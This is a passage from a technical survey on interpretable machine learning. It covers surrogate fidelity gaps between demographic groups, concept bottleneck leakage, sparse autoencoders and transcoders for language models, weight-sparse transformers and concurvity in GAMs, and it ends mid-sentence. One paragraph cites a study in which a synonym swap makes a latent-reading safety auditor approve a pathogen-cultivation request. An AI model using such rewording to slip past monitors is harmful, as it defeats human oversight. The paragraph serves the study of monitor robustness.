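Real errors cluster this way because a small model has room only for patterns that affect many cases. An additive model leaves out interactions. A tree with seven leaves gains little from using one of them for 1% of the cases. A linear surrogate fails where the black box's output bends sharply. In Eshbaugh's housing data, for example, fidelity was about 0.65 overall but only 0.29 among the lowest incomes.

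The cases a surrogate copies badly can also belong mostly to one group of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity separately for groups defined by sex or race. Fidelity here is the share of cases on which the surrogate and the black box make the same prediction. They trained black boxes on four datasets, then fitted GAMs, small trees and local linear surrogates from LIME to the outputs. The table shows how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average when the black box was a neural network.

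| Outcome | Groups | GAM | Tree | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 13.5 | 11.5 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Most of the gaps are about a point, but those on the bar exam data are large enough to make the average misleading. The worst-served group was not always the smallest. Local surrogates that used fewer features had larger gaps, so shortening an explanation can make it less fair.

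These gaps matter to anyone who uses a surrogate to check a black box for discrimination. Suppose the black box approves one group more often than another, and the surrogate overstates the first group's approval rate by 3 percentage points and understates the second's by 2. The difference between the groups then looks 5 points larger than it is. Errors in the other direction can hide real discrimination.

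Balagopalan and colleagues tried several remedies. Giving each group equal weight when training the tree did not reliably help. Retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets. They also trained fairer black boxes. On the bar exam data, this cut the tree's average fidelity gap between groups from 7.4 points to 0.8, but when they measured fidelity by AUC, the gap went from 5.8 points to 7.0.

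Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) later found similar differences in feature attributions. *Gender Bias in Explainability* tested six attribution methods on five language models, mostly with pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Explanation quality differed significantly between male and female sentences in 72% of 5,040 combinations of model, method, dataset, quality measure and training run, and the difference was more than trivial in 55%. These figures are weak evidence of how often a GAM or tree would have the same problem, because attributions are not surrogates and many of the tests asked the model to identify the gender in the sentence, which makes a difference more likely.

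### Repairs that keep the whole model readable

Pair terms like those in an EBM can supply missing interactions, but the reader can no longer see a feature's effect in one place. An EBM fitted to the bike-sharing data spreads the effect of the hour over a curve and seven heatmaps. Changing the hour from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowers predicted rentals by 257 to 430 in nine cases out of ten, depending on the other features.

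*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes to split the data into regions instead. Its model, called CALM, may have several curves for one feature, and simple conditions on the other features decide which curve applies:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_j^(r)(x_j)

Here r is the region containing the case, and each feature has its own set of regions. On the bike data, the hour has one curve for working days, which peaks at the morning and evening commutes, and another for days off, which has a broad peak around midday. The same move from 8 am to 10 am now lowers the prediction by 353 on every working day.

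Training starts with a black box, by default XGBoost's boosted trees. For each feature that seems to interact with others, the algorithm varies the feature's value and records how the black box's prediction changes for each case. It then grows a small tree that separates cases whose predictions change in different ways. It keeps only the trees that improve an additive copy of the black box, since one interaction would otherwise produce two trees, one for each feature. Finally, it discards the black box and fits the curves to the real outcomes.

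On 24 datasets, CALM was never clearly less accurate than an EBM without pair terms. Compared with an EBM that had pair terms, CALM was clearly more accurate on one dataset, about equal on 12 and clearly less accurate on 11. Where XGBoost was more accurate than the plain additive model, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap. It added about eight curves, while the EBM with pair terms used about 15 heatmaps.

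The user chooses how complex the model is by setting the depth of the trees. In regression, trees of depth one closed 17% of the gap to XGBoost, depth two 37% and depth three 49%, while the typical number of interactions roughly doubled with each level. Counting the curves also understates how hard the plots become to read. In the bike model, the curves for temperature and year switch between 6 and 7 am, so moving a case across that point adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the hour's own curve does not show. A dotted line on the plot marks the jump.

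In a study of 25 people, participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour using CALM's plots and 34% using an additive model's curve and heatmaps. The researchers did not balance the order in which people saw the two sets of plots, so practice may have affected the result.

### Repairs that bring back a black box

One such repair is a hybrid model, which leaves cases its rules don't cover to a black box. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) shows that the share of cases the rules handle, called transparency, can be hard to control. In one method, the user can adjust transparency only through a reward for covering more cases. On an income dataset, a slight increase in the reward made transparency jump from zero to a half, and the result also changed with the random seed.

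Another option is to use both models on every case, with the black box predicting only what the readable model got wrong. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, started with a logistic regression and trained boosted trees on its residuals:

prediction = p + α × r

Here p is the probability from the logistic regression, r is the trees' estimate of its error, and the weight α is larger when p is close to ½. On Taiwanese credit card data, the AUC was 0.719 for the logistic regression, 0.776 for the combination and 0.775 for XGBoost alone. On survey data from four East African countries, used to predict who has a bank account, the figures were 0.854, 0.869 and 0.873. The correction therefore closed the whole gap between the logistic regression and XGBoost on the credit card data, and most of it on the survey data.

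But the readable part no longer fully explains the prediction. Kanziga and colleagues calculate its share as p / (p + |α × r|) and call a prediction fully interpretable if the share is at least 0.9. Only about 6% of cases in either dataset qualified. They treat predictions with a share below 0.7 as opaque, which included 59% of those in the East African data. Predictions were opaque for 66% of rural people and 48% of urban people, and for 68% of people with at most primary education and 36% of those with more. The rate did not differ between men and women.

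This suggests that disadvantaged people are more likely to get a decision that nobody can explain, but much of the difference may come from the measure itself. If p is 0.05 and the correction is 0.03, the share is 0.63 and the prediction counts as opaque. If p is 0.80 and the correction is the same, the share is 0.96. Rural and less educated people have fewer bank accounts, so their predictions would tend to count as opaque even if the corrections were the same size for everyone. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the share depends on which outcome counts as positive. If the same models were used to predict who does not have an account, the two shares would be 0.97 and 0.87.

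### Images and named concepts

Researchers have tested the same repairs for longer in image recognition. Using fewer pixels does not make an image model readable, so they first have a network translate the image into concepts that people have names for. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced the standard design. A neural network takes a photograph of a bird and scores concepts such as "curved beak" or "red wing", and a second, usually simple, model predicts the species from those scores alone. A user can see which concepts led to the prediction, correct any that are wrong, and get a new prediction. The original experiments tested the design on identifying 200 bird species and grading the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays.

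The translation from pixels to concepts remains a black box, but everything the label depends on is meant to pass through the named concepts. The model's accuracy therefore suffers if the list of concepts leaves out something important, and a complete list is hard to write. Many models add a residual channel, a set of unnamed variables that the network computes from the image and passes to the final step alongside the concepts.

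In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested this on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, after cutting the list of concepts from 85 to nine. Adding a residual channel of unnamed variables raised accuracy by 23 points. But the channel may contradict a user's corrections. If the network wrongly predicts that an animal has no stripes, correcting that concept doesn't change unnamed variables that reflect the same mistake. Their model therefore learns how the concepts and the unnamed variables vary together, and adjusts both when a user corrects one concept.

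A model can also rely on a residual channel when it doesn't need to. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured this reliance by replacing the channel's contents with values that do not depend on the image, then counting how many predictions stayed the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the channel, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. They then added a penalty for relying on it. On photographs of celebrities, the most accurate model with a linear final step scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights in the final step belonged to unnamed variables without the penalty, but to concepts such as grey hair with it.

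The penalty reduced accuracy much more when the task was to add two handwritten digits. The concepts identify the digits in the images, so they contain all the information needed, but a linear final step cannot turn them into the right sum. Most of the models with simple final steps either depended on the channel or were inaccurate. They lacked interactions between concepts, as in the exclusive-or problem, and a more flexible final step would supply these without any unnamed information.

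*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids a residual channel by training the final step partly on a black box's outputs, much as one would train a surrogate. This adds no unreadable component, but it cannot make up for a missing concept. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". Yet one of their conditions for an interpretable model is that its concepts fully determine its output. If two images share all their concepts but have different labels, a model that meets this condition must get at least one of them wrong, whatever its design. Resolving the conflict requires finding and naming the missing concept.

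### Information that leaks through the concepts

Even without a residual channel, concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. A network could give the beaks of one species a "curved" score of 0.91 and those of another 0.93, and the final step could learn to tell the species apart by that difference. Researchers call this leakage, which occurs when a concept's score gives more information about the label than the concept's true value does.

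*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined the bird photographs that most of these studies use. People had recorded which features they could see in each picture. When the researchers trained classifiers on these records alone, the best one named the right species only 37.5% of the time. Studies of concept models commonly report more than 70%. The records are noisy, and a network may use degrees of redness where a person ticked a box, so 37.5% is not a strict limit. But noise seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

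Much of the explanation lies in how researchers prepare the data. To reduce noise, they usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. A bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch is still labelled as having black legs if that is the majority label for its species. These shared labels match what people saw in the individual photograph only about 82% of the time. A network can get all of them right by recognising the species and then inferring its usual features, although it is supposed to identify the features first and use them to predict the species.

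Saralajew and colleagues tested this by limiting how much of the image the network could use for each concept. When it could use the whole image, a new classifier recovered the species from the concept scores 72% of the time. When each score had to come from a small patch, this fell to 43%, close to what the human records support. Even then, the network often used the bird's head to score its body, wings and tail. In another popular design, which represents each concept by a long list of numbers, covering a part of the bird barely changed the scores for that part.

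This makes the model harder to correct. If the score for "curved beak" really reflects the whole bird, the final step has learned to treat it as evidence about the species. When a user looks at the beak and changes the score, they mean to correct only that feature, but the final step treats the change as information about the whole bird.

The usual safeguards do not fully solve the problem. One is to train the concept network first and freeze it, so that it never learns directly from the species labels. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes this as a zero-leakage protocol, and its model still reaches 72% with 16 concepts and 74% with 112. But if the concept labels are the same for every photograph of a species, the network can learn to recognise species from those labels alone. Another safeguard, rounding every score to yes or no, removes the difference between 0.91 and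 0.93, but the pattern of answers can still identify the species.

Results from leakage tests also need careful interpretation. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, which should make the concepts useless, so any remaining accuracy must come from leakage. The paper's own model passed, while one that uses continuous concept scores leaked strongly. But the test doesn't show whether a network trained on the correct labels relies on the right part of the bird. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much more information each concept score gives about the label than the true concept does. The ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052. The apparent best design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image, so its concept scores didn't need to contain any information about the label.

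Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is useful. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and models that limit leakage lose more accuracy as the list gets shorter. On this view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when users correct its concepts. Training can encourage this by penalising wrong predictions made after all the concepts have been corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but argues that no concept model can fully explain its predictions if its list is incomplete.

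That reply seems to overlook a difference between the two kinds of model. A model without leakage may be wrong because a concept is missing, but its concepts still explain its prediction, and a user who finds the error can tell that the list of concepts is incomplete. A model with leakage may be right for reasons that the list does not show. Debot and Marra point out that even a model that responds well to corrections can get much of its information from elsewhere. Benign leakage may be a reasonable choice for someone who wants an accurate model that experts can steer, but it is a poor one for someone who has to give the real reasons for a decision.

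## Can the inside of a language model be replaced with readable parts?

A language model takes text divided into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. No small tree or formula can replace a whole language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with 67 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. Even this model takes up to 512 tokens at a time and gives probabilities to 50,277 possible next tokens. A tree with seven leaves could give only seven different forecasts. An additive model with a curve for each position would also fail, because the next token often depends on how several words combine, and those words can be anywhere in the text.

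Researchers therefore keep the model's overall structure and swap some of its internal parts for more readable ones. They call the result a replacement model. Each new part is a surrogate for one step of the calculation rather than for the whole calculation.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, h, for each token. Its layers update this list in turn, and each layer makes two updates:

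h′ = h + attention(h and the lists of earlier tokens)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information from one token to another. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small neural network that works on each token separately. The MLP is hard to read because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that the network represents more concepts than its lists have entries, so the concepts overlap. This causes little trouble as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

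A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites h as a much longer list, a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

a = φ(W₁h + b₁)

rebuilt h = W₂a + b₂

The function φ sets weak entries to zero, and training determines the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. Researchers call the entries of the vector a "features" or "latents"; "latents" avoids confusion with the input features of a table. Another language model usually labels each latent by summarising the texts that activate it.

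A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It takes the MLP's input and tries to produce the MLP's output, so it imitates what the layer computes, while an autoencoder only describes what the layer's activity contains. In their simplest form, both minimise

loss = (target − output)² + λ × (sum of the latents' activations)

where the target is h for an autoencoder and MLP(h′) for a transcoder. The second term is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer active latents for a person to read but makes the imitation worse, much as Rudin's price per rule trades the size of a rule list against its errors. Some methods drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each token.

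### Measuring the cost

A small reconstruction error is harmless if later layers ignore it and serious if they don't. To find out, researchers put the replacement into the running model and let it predict text. They then compute the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next). Bushnaq and colleagues' model has a loss of 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.71, or 6.7%, for the right token. A rise in this loss means lower accuracy. For fidelity, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

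KL = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the original and the replacement give to token t. The sum covers all tokens and is zero when p(t) and q(t) are equal for every token.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, 2025) compared the two designs and a "skip" transcoder, which adds a linear function of the MLP's input to the output. To score readability, they had a language model describe a latent and then use the description to guess which of 100 passages activated it. Half did, so random guessing would score 50%. Each replacement in the table had 32 active latents per token.

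| Model | Replacement | Correct guesses | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Autoencoder | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Pythia 160M | Transcoder | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Pythia 160M | Skip transcoder | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 71.7% | 1.50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip transcoder | 79.4% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 79.6% | 0.53% |

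Transcoder latents were easier to describe than the autoencoder's, but the plain transcoder raised the loss more. The difference was larger with 64 active latents, where the plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.46% and the autoencoder by 0.79%. Only the skip transcoder did better than the autoencoder on both measures. Paulo and colleagues conclude that its linear term does not reduce readability, but their scores cover only the latents. The linear term carries unlabeled information around the latents, like the residual channel in a concept bottleneck model, and nobody had yet examined what it contains.

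### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a model's MLPs at once with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP, so a concept that several layers build up gradually needs only one latent. They trained versions with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. About a hundred latents are active for any one token.

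Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for the 18-layer model only on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. The largest replacement ranked the same next token first as the original on 50% of these prompts. Because the original was right on all of them, the replacement was also right half the time. Easier prompts give much higher figures. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion adjustable numbers, measured on prompts from its own tasks. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts.

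Compounding errors are part of the problem. Each transcoder was trained on the original model's activity, but in the replacement model it receives inputs that earlier transcoders have distorted.

Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by building a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from that run. The local model then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt. This match is not evidence that the latents are right, because adding back the errors would produce it for any transcoder, however bad.

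The errors remain visible in the attribution graph, a diagram of how active latents influence one another and the output. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote their first letters, and from there to the answer. Each reconstruction error has its own node, with arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph shows what an error affects but not what caused it. The graph also doesn't show why the attention step moved information from one word to another.

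These graphs are too large to read whole. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes while keeping 80% of the explained behaviour, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. To check a graph, the researchers strengthened or weakened a latent's direction in the original model and tested whether the rest of the model changed as the graph predicted. The results generally matched the graphs, with some deviations.

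### Better reconstruction is not always better behaviour

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found in *ReSAE* that reconstructing each layer more closely can be the wrong aim, even if errors compound across layers. Much of a layer's activity repeats that of earlier layers, and autoencoders trained separately on several layers all use latents to represent this repeated activity. The researchers used a linear map to predict each layer's activity from an earlier layer's, and trained the autoencoder only on what the map did not predict.

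They tested this on four layers of Pythia 1.4B. The new autoencoders explained 78% to 86% of the variance in the activity, depending on the number of active latents, while ordinary ones explained 82% to 90%. But with 160 or more active latents per layer, the model predicted text better when the new autoencoders replaced all four layers than when ordinary ones did, though the ordinary ones did better with very few active latents. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the new autoencoders raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, and ordinary ones by 1.59 to 2.37.

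A replacement can explain most of the variance in a layer's activity without preserving the model's behavior. Suppose the activity varies in two directions, with variances of 99 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A replacement that keeps only the first direction explains 99% of the variance but loses everything the later layers use.

The comparison slightly favours the new method, because its reconstruction of a later layer also uses the latents of earlier layers. Even its best result on Gemma is poor, since it raises the loss by 0.74, which roughly halves the typical probability of the right token. The new autoencoders also usually did worse in a test where researchers delete latents to stop a classifier from using a misleading cue.

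Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found the same separation without adding new latents. For each token, they kept only the few dozen most active neurons of an MLP and set the rest to zero. This alone worked badly. After they trained a linear map to correct each MLP's trimmed output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's, by KL divergence, than with transcoders, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better. The map does not make the neurons harder to read, since each one still pushes the output in a single fixed direction. But they trained the map partly to match the original model's predictions and used published transcoders unchanged, which may have given the neurons an advantage.

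They also found that many transcoder latents are near-copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most models they examined, these copies account for about half or more of all latent activity. When they trained a transcoder with about a million latents twice, from different random starting points, only about 22,000 latents appeared both times, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. The latents that appeared only once may depend more on the starting point than on the language model. Shi and colleagues similarly warn that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

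Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The phrase appeared in 76% of the texts that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent, but in almost none of those that most strongly activated the best neuron. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as latents when they are highly active, but their weaker activations mix several meanings.

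### When the outputs match but the steps differ

Even a replacement with no reconstruction error can misrepresent how the model works. Lange and colleagues showed this in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* (2026), using a network they had built by hand. The network takes four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d, and outputs yes if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them.

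A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents was ever active. Its first-layer latents formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly, with one latent for each of the four input combinations where the answer is yes. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the network works in one step, when it needs two.

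The sparsity penalty encourages this. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on an active latent depends on the combined length of its contributions to all layers. Two contributions of length 1 at right angles have a combined length of √2, or about 1.41. Giving an existing latent a second contribution therefore adds about 0.41, while a new latent in the later layer would add 1. Lange and colleagues found signs of the same shortcut in real models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. This imbalance did not appear when each transcoder served only its own layer. The evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true steps in GPT-2.

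One commenter on the work replied that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Accurate predictions may be enough for someone who wants a fast copy of the model, but someone checking whether the model computed an answer or had memorized it needs to see the intermediate steps.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) make a more formal criticism in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers usually test replacements on ordinary text, so they ask what happens when someone rephrases it. In their example, a safety auditor reads the latents and blocks a request about cultivating a pathogen. After a synonym swap, the strongest latents concern workplace culture, and the auditor allows the reworded request.

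They compared the 20 strongest latents before and after a change of wording in five models. When they replaced one word with a synonym, between about 11 and 18 of the 20 stayed the same, averaging over layers. When a language model rephrased the sentence, only about 5 to 14 did. To get a guarantee instead of examples, they define a transcoder as δ-equivalent to an MLP on a set of inputs if

largest entry of |MLP(h′) − transcoder(h′)| ≤ δ for every h′ in the set

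A search for bad inputs gives a lower limit on the true δ, and a verifier proves an upper limit. For GPT-2, both limits were higher in later layers, so the increase is not just due to a weakness of the verifier. Retraining one autoencoder with the upper limit included in the loss cut that limit by about 90% and left fewer latents active, but the proof still guaranteed only that two or three of the 20 strongest latents would stay the same.

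The criticism has two weaknesses. GPT-2's own predicted next token changed after 21% of the single-synonym swaps, and a faithful replacement should change when the model does. The input sets also include blends of the internal activity for different wordings, and these blends may not correspond to any real sentence.

### Splitting the weights themselves

A transcoder puts something new in place of the MLP, so its latents need not correspond to anything in the original network. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split each weight matrix W of their 67-million-number model into simple parts:

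W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each part reads one direction of its input, v_c, and writes one direction of output, u_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A second network estimates, for every token, how much each part matters, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training weakens the parts estimated not to matter, sometimes at random and sometimes in whatever combination does the most damage, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. This is stricter than removing all the unneeded parts together. If two parts cancel each other out, removing both does no harm but removing only one does, so the method has to count both as needed.

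The decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, of which 205 matter for an average token. To put the losses in context, Bushnaq and colleagues report what fraction of the original model's training computation would have reached the same loss.

| Parts in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
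| Parts with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows why a small rise in loss can be misleading. Running only the parts judged important raises the loss by 0.23, to a level the original model had reached after an eighth of its training. The importance estimates also fail in the worst case. A short search for damaging ways to weaken the supposedly unneeded parts produced a KL divergence of 0.83, and a search eight times as long produced 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue, however, that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable.

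With the usual training for each method, this decomposition had a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objectives, so it came largely from training on the model's final predictions instead of each layer's output. Apart from loss, the decomposition still has the advantages that it covers attention as well as the MLPs and that people can edit its parts, because they are pieces of the model's real weights. Bushnaq and colleagues changed how the model predicts emotions by manually rewriting the relevant parts.

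### Models trained to be readable

Instead of replacing parts of a finished model, researchers can train a readable one from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

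The researchers measured readability with 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and other internal units, with their connections) that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on general code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

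One circuit with only nine connections predicts whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP has one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

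A second circuit closes nested lists. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. From reading the circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability when given long lists.

Sparse models are more readable, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser raises the loss and shrinks the circuits, trading accuracy for readability. Spreading the same number of nonzero weights over a wider network reduced both the loss and the size of the circuits. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the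 method to produce a readable model as capable as the best commercial ones.

The 20 tasks were also simple, and a small circuit for one task does not explain what its weights do elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on general text. They set a weight to zero, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied:

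recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored by the rule − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and the rule reduces that increase to 0.0002, the recovery is 0.8. A rule passed if it recovered at least 0.75, its opposite recovered at most 0.25, it applied to no more than half of the tokens, and it worked reliably on new text.

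By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model were interpretable, compared with 0.4% in a dense model, Pythia 70M, but the two models were also trained on different text. In a fairer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same design, both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that passes the test. The figures for dense models may be low partly because the test is applied to individual weights. Their computations could be readable in other units, such as the parts that Bushnaq and colleagues extract.

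Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each layer from one model to the other. In one test, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change had a weaker effect in a second task, which tested whether a line of code should end in a colon. Because a sparse copy of an entire commercial model would cost too much, they suggest training bridged models only on narrow kinds of behaviour that matter for safety, such as deception or refusing requests.

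## What happens when input features are correlated?

People read a model's weights or curves to learn which features matter and how. They can do so only if the data determine those weights and curves. When two features rise and fall together, the data determine their joint effect but not how much of it belongs to each, so models with very different weights can predict equally well. Explanations of black-box models have the same problem.

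### One prediction from many sets of weights

Suppose that an outcome is the sum of two features plus random noise:

y = x₁ + x₂ + noise

Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.99. The noise also has a variance of 1, so no model can have a mean squared error below 1. The table gives the errors of four linear models, first on new cases with the same correlation and then on cases where the features are uncorrelated.

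| Model | Error if ρ = 0.99 | Error if ρ = 0 | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | Both features matter equally |
| 2·x₁ | 1.02 | 3.00 | Only x₁ matters |
| 2·x₂ | 1.02 | 3.00 | Only x₂ matters |
| 3·x₁ − x₂ | 1.08 | 9.00 | x₂ lowers the outcome |

The model 2·x₁ does well because x₁ is a close substitute for x₂. The difference between the two features has a variance of only 2(1 − ρ) = 0.02, which equals the extra error. A test set would need about 800 cases for a gap this small to reach twice its standard error. The choice of weights matters for accuracy only if something breaks the correlation between the features, as in the third column.

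A penalty on the number of terms makes this kind of substitution more likely. Dropping one feature adds about 0.02 to the error, so a penalty of more than 0.02 per term will leave a single feature, selected by chance.

Even without a penalty, the estimated weights are unreliable. The variance inflation factor measures how much correlation increases the variance of an estimated weight:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

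When the correlation between two features is 0.99, the variance inflation factor is 1/0.0199, or about 50. With 100 training cases, the standard error of each weight rises from about 0.1 to 0.7, so two weights that should both be 1 could easily come out as 1.7 and 0.3. But when one is too high, the other is almost always too low, and the standard error of their sum is only 0.1. The fitted model's expected error on new cases is about 1.02 whether the correlation is 0 or 0.99, so the correlation makes this model much harder to interpret without making it less accurate.

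### Curves that can trade places

GAMs have a more general version of the problem, called concurvity. It occurs when some curve of one feature is nearly equal to a sum of curves of the others:

h_i(x_i) ≈ Σ h_j(x_j), summing over the other features

When features are correlated, a function h_i of feature i may nearly equal a sum of functions h_j of the other features. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) explain in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that a modeller can then add any multiple of h_i to the curve for feature i and subtract the same multiple of each h_j from the other curves. The predictions hardly change, but the plots may change completely. Flexible curves make this easier because they offer more ways to approximate a function of one feature with functions of the others.

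A table of correlations between the raw features can miss concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ is normally distributed around zero and x₂ is its absolute value. The two features have no linear correlation, but if the outcome equals x₂, a GAM can predict it perfectly with a straight line for x₂, a V-shaped curve for x₁, or any blend of the two.

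Real GAMs disagree in this way. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several training methods on ten datasets. The best four had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866. One dataset recorded whether 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. On these data, a GAM made of splines had an AUC of 0.743 and showed a strong effect of race. A "greedy" variant of the EBM, which improves only the most useful curve at each step, had an AUC of 0.745 and showed almost no effect of race. In the spline model, predicted risk rose steeply with length of stay in jail, but a third GAM, with an AUC of 0.742, had a flat curve for that feature.

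The greedy method probably assigns the effect of race to stronger features that correlate with it. An ordinary EBM, which takes the features in turn, had the same AUC as the spline model and showed a much larger effect of race than the greedy variant. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the ordinary EBM, its overall loss rose by only 0.1%, so the other features could replace nearly all of the predictive value of race. The loss for Asian defendants rose by 6%, though there were only 31 of them. Someone who checks a sparse model for racial bias may therefore see a flat curve for race and wrongly conclude that the data contain no bias.

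Correlation does not explain every difference between the curves. In intensive care records, someone had filled in missing oxygen measurements with the average value, mostly for healthier patients. The EBM's curve showed a sharp drop in risk at that value, while the spline smoothed it over. Chang and colleagues also generated artificial outcomes from known curves and found that each method was best at recovering curves of its own kind. They recommend GAMs built from trees, such as the EBM, which one of them, Caruana, helped develop. They concede that there is no easy way to tell which GAM is causally correct.

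### What it costs to separate the curves

Siems and colleagues try to make the curves unique by adding a penalty during training:

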